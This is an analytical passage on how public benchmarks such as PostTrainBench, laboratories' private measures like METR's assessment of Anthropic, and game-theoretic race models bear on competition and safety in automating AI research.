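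The leading companies' scores show no sign that publication sped up their progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 23.2%. Both models came out before the paper, so their developers could not have trained for the test, yet the score rose 13 points in five months. Between February and July, when GPT-5.6 Sol appeared, the top score in these tables rose another 13 points. Later points are harder to earn, so keeping the same pace could have taken some extra effort. The simplest reading, however, is that the companies were already improving at this work and PostTrainBench measured that improvement.

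### What close scores can hide

The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within about three points of one another on the official leaderboard in autumn 2026. The gap was smaller in March, when the companies' best models scored 23.2%, 21.6% and 21.4%.

Chance alone could produce a difference of this size. Three runs of Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and three runs of GPT-5.2 had one of 2.4. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

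√((1.8² + 2.4²) / 3) ≈ 1.7,

which is almost as large as the 1.8 points between them. The test could not show which of the two was better, and it could not show that they were equal either.

Similar averages can also come from very different results on the separate benchmarks, as *TrainExplorer*'s figures show:

| Target benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
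| Tool calling | 94.4 | 47.1 | 9.7 | 47.9 |
| Short programs | 64.0 | 47.3 | 62.3 | 52.5 |
| School mathematics | 69.5 | 68.9 | 76.3 | 72.7 |
| Creative writing | 26.4 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 27.0 |
| Weighted average | 36.2 | 32.9 | 32.0 | 31.7 |

Kimi K3 finished within a point of Opus 4.8 despite nearly failing at tool calling. If Kimi K3 had matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that benchmark, its average would have been about 38%, the highest in the table. Readers can't tell from the averages why it did so badly there. Grok 4.5 scored exactly 1.5% on tool calling, the same as the untrained models, which could mean that its training never worked or that the judge disqualified its runs. A laboratory would respond very differently to those two problems.

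Some high scores come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, rather than from better research. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models under the same conditions, apart from reasoning effort. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%. DeepSeek's model used distillation in ten runs, mostly on medical advice and creative writing, while GPT-5.5 never used it. Distillation is a sensible choice for an engineer with ten hours, but it requires a stronger model that someone else has already trained, and a laboratory at the frontier has no such model to copy. The comparison also favoured DeepSeek because its model ran at maximum reasoning effort and GPT-5.5 at medium.

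*TrainExplorer* provides the clearest evidence that the scaffold matters. Its scaffold gives an agent a library of over 300 research papers, from which one part of the system lists possible training methods. Other parts then test changes to the data or the training one at a time to show which change helped. With this scaffold, GLM-5.2's score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, above GPT-5.6 Sol's in Codex. The agent also switched strategy 37.5% of the time, up from 9.5%. A trailing company can thus pass a leader on this benchmark without a better model. However, the leader could use the same scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score with it is unknown.

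### From a test to a supply of training tasks

PostTrainBench has only 28 tasks, too few to train an agent well, and an agent trained on them would just be learning the test. But the task format is easy to copy: each task has a base model, a goal, a time limit and a program that computes the score. RSI-Dojo, by Gao's team from ByteDance and three universities, automatically creates new tasks in this format.

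The process starts with papers from seven leading conferences over three years and an existing collection of evaluations. A program searches titles and abstracts for signs of a new dataset, and an agent checks whether the data and a usable test exist. This produced 547 candidates. For each one, an agent finds the data, works out how the original researchers scored it, installs the software and confirms that the scoring runs. The team dropped datasets with fewer than 50 examples and capped the rest at 300. After these steps, 315 tasks worked.

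The last filter removes tasks that would teach an agent little. A small base model and the stronger GPT-5-mini both attempt each task, which stays only if their scores differ by at least ten percentage points. A task leaves little to improve if both models score above 80%, and may be too hard for training to make a difference if both score below 20%. After the team also removed tasks with unreliable scoring, 281 remained across ten fields, from general knowledge to finance.

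Gao and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate frontier models' best attempts at the tasks, rather than using reinforcement learning. Each attempt could last up to five hours. The team kept an attempt only if it avoided known bad habits, such as trying one setting after another without looking at what had gone wrong, and produced a model that scored better than before. This left 324 attempts, which the team divided into 1,240 training examples.

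The two checks worked better together than separately. On PostTrainBench Lite, agents trained on attempts that passed only the check on habits scored 30.7%, those trained on attempts that passed only the check on results scored 26.1%, and those trained on attempts that passed both scored 53.3%. Each check removes examples that the other would let through, because a better result can come from luck or a clumsy process, and a tidy process can fail to improve the result.

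The gains on the full PostTrainBench were large:

| Agent | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1 | 30.0 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 27.8 | | |
| GLM-5.2, for comparison | 29.5 | | |

Before training, the larger Qwen model completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 tasks. Afterwards it did so in all 28 and improved the base model in 26. It learned basic skills, such as making sure that a trained model stops writing when its answer is complete, and it learned to study failed cases before choosing new data.

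The comparison between each model and its own earlier version is fair, because both ran under the same conditions. Comparisons with the official leaderboard are less exact. The team used a weaker chip than the official one, which should lower scores, but it also downloaded in advance the datasets that other companies' agents had used, which it found in run logs on the PostTrainBench website. That should raise scores. The logs matter for the convergence claim because they give followers more than a shared target. A follower can start from the data that the leaders' agents chose, much as entrants to the speedrun start from the last record-holder's code.

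RSI-Dojo supports the redirection premise in a way that MLE-bench did not. The MLE-bench competitors mostly built scaffolds around finished models, whereas Gao and colleagues changed the models themselves, using tasks in PostTrainBench's format and measuring success mainly by its scores. Their team was small and used Alibaba's open-weight models, so this does not show that ByteDance reorganised the training of its own frontier models. *RSI-Prime* (2026), also from November, extends the approach with more reliable examples and more detailed feedback on long experiments.

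The method could help trailing AI companies more than leading ones. It is cheap by the standards of AI companies. If each of the 324 sessions used one chip for the full five hours, they took 1,620 chip-hours, which would cost less than $5,000 at the H100 prices that Rank and colleagues quote. Discarded attempts, the frontier models' fees and the final training would add to this. The code and the data are online, and a model trained this way can match one stronger than the models it learned from, as the larger Qwen model did with GLM-5.2 on the full test. A leading company that already generates training environments with its own tools gains less from a free set of 281 tasks.

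Imitating frontier models gives a follower the skills those models already have, but little help where they fail. The trained agent scored zero on competition mathematics in PostTrainBench Lite. Gao and colleagues had included hard mathematics among the training tasks, but the frontier models rarely made progress on it, so almost no mathematics attempts passed the filter. The agent was also weak on creative writing, where large gains often depend on distillation, which its training examples did not include. The team also did not use the trained agent to improve its own successor, which would be closer to automated AI research than training small models for one benchmark at a time.

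### Many tests of the same work

PostTrainBench soon had company. Gao and colleagues list several related tests from the following months:

| Test | Date | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent² RL-Bench | April 2026 | Design, debug and run reinforcement learning |
| CurationBench | June 2026 | Find, filter and revise training data |
| RSIBench-Data | July 2026 | Improve the data for a fixed model, using the results of earlier attempts |
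| Evo-Bench | August 2026 | Improve an agent's scaffold |
| HarnessDev | September 2026 | Build a scaffold from almost nothing, then improve it |

MLS-Bench, whose Lite version Alibaba reported for Qwen3.8-Max, is a further alternative.

With so many tests, a company can report the ones on which its model does best. Shared scores could then become as rare for AI research tests as Baack and colleagues found them to be for benchmarks in general. PostTrainBench itself has four versions, three of the full test and OpenAI's Lite. In Gao and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% on the full test and 53.0% on Lite, so a reader who confused the two would think the model's ability had almost doubled.

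Researchers have nevertheless kept returning to PostTrainBench so far. Gao and colleagues describe five earlier projects that tried to raise scores on it with better scaffolds or data tools, and *TrainExplorer* adds another. A test with many published results appeals to anyone who wants to show an improvement, which gives an early benchmark an advantage over later ones.

Having many tests also makes scores harder to compare, but it doesn't necessarily send laboratories in different directions. Choosing good training data helps with PostTrainBench, CurationBench and RSIBench-Data, so two companies could report scores on different tests and still be training the same skill. Whether this happens depends on how well training for one test carries over to another. Gao and colleagues plan to extend their tasks to cover work like RSIBench-Data's. Their current results suggest the benefit may not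 spread far, because their agent did best on science questions, school mathematics and medical advice, where it had seen many similar tasks.

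## What laboratories measure in private

The largest AI companies don't have to rely on public benchmarks, because they set their own goals for automating AI research, build tests from problems in their own projects and record how much their staff use AI. If a company uses these private measures to decide what to work on, publishing one more benchmark is unlikely to change its choice. A smaller rival without such measures may still need the public ones.

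### Goals the companies set themselves

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, as a step toward an automated researcher in March 2028. OpenAI presented the intern on time, meant for well-defined tasks that people choose and check. The company had described the goal as a role, with no score to reach, so it had to decide for itself whether it had met the goal.

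Altman gave these dates a year after MLE-bench appeared, but OpenAI already had a similar ambition in July 2023, when it set up a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", a system that would study how to keep AI under control. Such a system would need many of the skills that AI R&D requires. OpenAI also wrote MLE-bench, so the aim more likely led to the test than the other way round.

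Its rivals talk in similar terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away" (quoted in Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Anthropic states the aim in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", in which AI improves its own successors, as the company's core business plan. He says Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company that believes this has a stronger reason to automate its research than a published ranking could give it.

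### Tests made from a laboratory's own work

OpenAI and Anthropic describe some of their private tests in public documents. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. As with the 41 bugs in the GPT-6 Astra tests, rivals cannot train on these problems, and a model that solves them would have saved OpenAI time. But nobody can run the same test on another company's model, so the results cannot show which company is ahead.

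METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists three private sources that Anthropic relied on for its February 2026 report on the risks of its models: internal suites of AI research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model. Private tests can saturate, as public ones do. According to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, one Anthropic system card described all the company's AI R&D tests as close to saturation. The same card reported that heavy users' estimates of the speed-up from the model had a median of two times and a mean of over three.

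Such estimates are hard to trust, since the developers in METR's earlier trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. In its first review of the February report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

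Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) results on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of its "AI R&D Intel" team. The 11 model builders that Baack and colleagues studied highlighted slightly more benchmarks, 231, in all their 2025 announcements combined. Some of the 212 may be public tests that Anthropic runs without announcing the results, but a company with this many measures still has little to gain from another one.

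### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside account of a laboratory's private measures is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

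The data covered much more than finished models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the assessment that mentions measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. These forecasts suggest that Anthropic uses its own projections in planning. Access was also limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

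Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks.

| Analysis of AECI | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
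|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

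AECI is built from benchmark results, so Anthropic's private view of its progress overlaps with the public one, but outsiders usually lack the results of unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one large jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend once the internal models are included. A rival that follows the public scores may underestimate how fast the leader is moving.

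METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI working without human help was not yet contributing very significantly to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### How much faster the researchers must be

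Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if models improve twice as fast, the people building them must be working far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from using more computing to train models and partly from better methods. If computing grows at its old rate, methods have to supply all the extra progress. Let m be the share of earlier progress that came from methods. To double the total, methods must improve faster by a factor of

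(2 − (1 − m)) / m = (1 + m) / m.

If methods supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

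rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental computing).

With no extra computing, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal polls on the company's messaging system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Their agreement with Cotra's result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because her result depends heavily on her assumptions. If labour mattered less than computing in finding better methods, the required speed-up would be even larger. But her calculation shows how both numbers could be right, since researchers might work ten times faster while the models improve only twice as fast.

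Measuring code output isn't enough to establish how much AI speeds up research. Suppose that programming takes half of a researcher's time and that each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If AI made programming instant, the researcher could spend all day on the other work and would produce at most twice as much code. Kwa used a model of this kind to interpret Anthropic's published figures on code output, though he was giving his own opinion and colleagues at METR disagreed. If output more than doubled, the amount of other work per piece of code must have changed. A likely reason, which one Anthropic researcher gave METR, is that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. The extra experiments don't necessarily produce more good results.

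### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed.

| Published | Withheld |
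|---|---|
| The trend in benchmark scores, including unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| The estimate that progress has about doubled | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| The finding of no obvious bottleneck in the coming year | Details of the bottlenecks METR examined |
| AI's estimated share of the acceleration | Forecasts |

Anthropic evidently considers a final score much less useful to a rival than an explanation of how its models reached it. This is plausible because a benchmark score shows that something worked, while an intermediate measure might show which change to the training was responsible, sparing a rival many failed experiments. The spread of Muon from the speedrun's public code also supports this view.

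The redactions are weaker evidence about benchmarks themselves, because a laboratory can use a test every day to choose between its own ideas, while a score is a single fact. Anthropic also keeps its research test suites private, perhaps because a good test is worth hiding from rivals, or perhaps to keep the questions out of training data.

Companies can also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also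 disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company meets it when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
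- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to more computing or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

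In its S-1 at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended version on 10 November it wrote that it had. It based the later claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Four days before the amendment, Cotra had read METR's report as evidence that actual progress had already crossed the threshold.

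The policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, so either reading leads to the same result. The difference matters to outsiders, who cannot check an expectation that rests on private forecasts. No one could have determined from scores on RE-Bench, PostTrainBench or METR's time-horizon chart whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Google DeepMind's policy likewise lets the company use direct information about its own research. Decisions about whether a threshold has been met now rest on evidence that rivals do not share, rather than on benchmarks that might have given them a common warning.

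### Reporting how companies use AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track the real use of AI in research, and its effects, alongside test scores. Its authors argue that benchmark results are hard to translate into productivity, cover mainly software engineering, and give no indication of whether people can still oversee the work. Their 14 measures include AI R&D tests, but most concern what happens inside the company:

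| Measure | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from writing code to checking it |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How much authority the company has given its systems |
| Faults that reviewers missed | Whether human oversight still works |
| Distribution of computing | Which activities the company puts its processors to |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing paid researchers |

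If a laboratory spends $3 billion a year on computing and $1 billion on researchers, capital's share of that spending is 75%. If computing rises to $9 billion while spending on researchers stays the same, the share becomes 90%. AI may be doing more of the research, or the laboratory may just be training larger models, so the proposal combines several measures. For example, if AI makes more of the important decisions while reviewers find more faults in its work, the laboratory has cause for concern whatever its models score on benchmarks.

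One objection is that such disclosures would help competitors. Detailed internal figures could point a rival towards the most productive line of research, or help it raise money for that work. A careful company that published them might also help a careless one catch up. But rivals may already be moving as fast as they can and may know much of this from their own research, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. The risk depends on the measure. Staff numbers reveal little about how to train a better model, but a breakdown of computing use could show which methods a leading laboratory considers most promising.

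Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction between what to publish and what to keep private. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing and training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls the distribution of computing relatively straightforward for a company to track, but it may be one of the hardest measures to get a company to release. The proposal therefore allows for confidential reports to auditors or governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. A total would show how far the industry had automated its research without revealing the leader's work to its rivals, but it would also hide whether one company was far ahead of the rest. METR's work at Anthropic was a form of confidential reporting, and it shows the main drawback of that approach, which is that the public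 cannot check the conclusion it is given.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring people's speed outside the laboratories. The usual design compares people who have AI with people who don't, but it has become hard to carry out. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR began such a trial in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have understated AI's benefits. METR also struggled to time people who ran several agents at once.

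METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a pilot in which every participant worked with AI. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one in RE-Bench. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

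This figure compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with no AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear score, the kind on which AI tends to do best. But the method needs no confidential information, and METR could repeat it with models from several companies. The pilot could not measure how much Anthropic's researchers gain from their stronger unreleased models and the tools built for their work.

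## What models of technology races say about revealing rivals' progress

Each laboratory can learn something about where its rivals stand from a published score. In some mathematical models of races, this knowledge changes what the competitors do. Researchers have used the best-known models to study whether it makes a disaster more likely, with the rivals' abilities held fixed. In other models, a follower can learn from a leader or respond to its progress, so these models are more relevant to whether information closes the gap between rivals.

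### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

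A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability usually decides the race, and skimping on safety has little effect on who wins.

The model has three information conditions:

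- None: no team knows any team's capability, even its own.
- Private: each team knows only its own capability.
- Public: every team knows every capability.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams and public information, it depends on whether the follower is tempted to overtake. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if

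s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.8, a leader ahead by only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which leaves an 87.5% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth far more to the follower than the 0.1 it would get from letting the leader win. A leader ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which lowers the risk to 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

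Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest with no information in every row. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on enmity and μ. With private information, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low, and such a team usually wins only if its rival's capability is low too. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however capable they both are. As μ grows, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than pairs of closely matched teams, so public information becomes more dangerous than private information. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer.

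### A race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k_own − k_rival))),

where k is capability minus safety and m is the race's "decisiveness". A side whose k is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

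Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners. This is easiest to see when two equally capable rivals know that they are level and both choose safety s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, so it gains mεes/4. But it wins half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now less safe, which costs it ε/2. Gain and cost balance at

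s = 2 / (m × e),

or at 1 if that is lower. With an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

| Decisiveness | Safety level when tied | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 89% |
| No luck | 0 | 100% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is the most dangerous condition only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private information is riskier than public information when decisiveness is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. This threshold depends on the example's assumptions and is not an estimate for AI. Having no information is never riskier than having private information.

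Public information about rivals' progress makes them compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. The harder competition is very dangerous only if a small advantage almost guarantees victory. When luck plays a larger part, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States with private information respond less to a change in the role of luck, because they can't tell whether the race is close, and those with low capability go on taking risks.

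The model also allows for a loser that causes an accident, for instance by testing an immature system. Overall safety is then a weighted average of both sides' choices. If the winner's choice has a weight of 75%, a careful winner at 0.8 and a careless loser at 0.2 give an overall safety of 0.65. The race becomes riskier as the loser's choice counts for more, because each side suffers less from its own carelessness and so has less reason to be careful.

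It is hard to say how decisive the race to automate AI research is. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that top AI laboratories published their results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which doesn't fit the original model. They took this as a sign that the path was still uncertain. But a race can become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American programme had become secret and much larger. A company that sets a date for an automated researcher, as OpenAI has, may believe the path is fairly clear. If its rivals agree, publishing scores could be more dangerous now than it was a few years ago.

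### When scores give the wrong distance

Benchmark results fall somewhere between private and public information, because they are noisy and incomplete, and companies choose some of what they report.

Scores with a maximum tend to make rivals look closer over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses an argument that the scores of weaker and stronger models converge because both approach the same limit. If a model's score is 1 / (1 + exp(−ability)), models with abilities of 2 and 4 score 88% and 98%. If both abilities rise by 3, the scores become 99.3% and 99.9%. The difference in ability is still 2, but the difference in scores has fallen from ten percentage points to less than one.

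The model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates the possible effects of such errors. Suppose enmity, e, is 0.8 and both teams believe the published scores. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that, without luck, the follower chooses a safety level (1 − e) times the leader's, or a fifth of it here.

| True lead | Lead suggested by scores | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
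| 0.6 | 0.6 | Leader | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Leader | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Leader | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Follower | 0.15 | 85% |

If scores make the teams look closer than they are, the leader gives up precautions that it could have kept. If scores make the teams look further apart than they are, the leader becomes more careful, and the follower overtakes it by taking few precautions. The risk is almost as high as if both had known the truth. Making the lead look larger helps more when enmity is low. At an enmity of 0.4, making a lead of 0.1 look like 0.3 cuts the risk from 75% to 55%, because the follower that wins is more careful. All these errors matter less in a race that depends heavily on luck.

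Overstating a lead can also backfire. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, partly to discourage the United States from competing. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the Americans built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by backing up its claims. An AI company that announces an impressive score under its own test conditions could similarly alarm its rivals without convincing them that the race is lost.

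Even accurate scores may not make a company that is behind more cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simplified race tended to choose unsafe development when it gave them a chance to catch up. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict these choices after controlling for their position and the history of play. The analysis was exploratory, and the participants were not running companies. Models of races between states also give mixed results for large gaps between competitors. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

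### Do the rivals draw level?

In both race models, nothing a team learns can change its capability, so the models can't show that information helps a follower catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that such races are too short for states to increase their budgets much. The assumption suits a final sprint better than the years over which AI companies have been using public benchmarks.

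In these models, revealing capabilities can make the race closer without making the follower more capable, because a leader that knows its lead can use it to take more safety precautions. In the example with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the follower 0.15. Their scores are then equal, and the leader wins by the smallest possible margin. If neither had known anyone's capability, both would have chosen the same safety level and the leader would have finished 0.6 ahead.

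A leader may also wait for its rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies face a growing risk of losing everything. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, the leader may pause until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. The gap closes only because the leader is willing to give up its lead to avoid disaster.

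Such restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress. Suppose a company doing safety research advances at half its top speed, and rivals see a new model only after six months. A company that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before rivals can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, companies can sustain restraint only if this delay is short enough. Benchmarks run on released models don't shorten the delay, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator placed inside the companies, such as METR, could.

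But faster detection isn't always better. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two companies decides when to permanently stop development. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may race until disaster. With faster detection, each may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first if they only partly trust each other to act rationally. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

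### Followers that learn from leaders

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between countries, includes a follower that gains knowledge developed by the leader, so that it closes a fixed share of the gap each month. A simplified version is

next month's gap = gap + a − d × gap,

where a is how much more the leader adds each month through its own research, and d is the share of the gap that the follower closes by learning. The gap settles at a/d. If a is 1 and d is 10%, that is 10 units. If a public benchmark raised d to 15%, the gap would settle at 6.7. If it instead made both sides' own research 20% faster, a would rise to 1.2 and the gap in ability to 12. The follower's delay in months would stay the same, because both would be moving faster.

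The convergence claim depends mainly on whether a benchmark raises d. The model assumes that knowledge spreads but doesn't explain how. Published code such as Muon's fits that assumption better than a score alone. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which models how records are broken, similarly predicts faster progress when contestants can see and refine the best solution. Otherwise, they have to improve their own weaker solutions or attempt larger leaps.

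A score can still show that something is possible. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir's *Designing Dynamic Contests* models competitors who don't know whether a project is feasible and learn from one another's progress. A rival's progress makes success look more likely, but it can also discourage those who are behind, so revealing it could narrow or widen the gap. Lemus and Marshall's *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021) finds the same ambiguity in theory for the public leaderboards of online prediction contests, where some competitors may quit and others may keep working to remain competitive.

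In Ding's model (*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, 2026), a laboratory finds a dangerous ability in its AI system and decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced. A rival that thinks it can still catch up may then speed up by investing sooner, while one that considers the lead insurmountable may be discouraged. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from a faster rival, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such a finding warn the public, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to those who need to act, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings.

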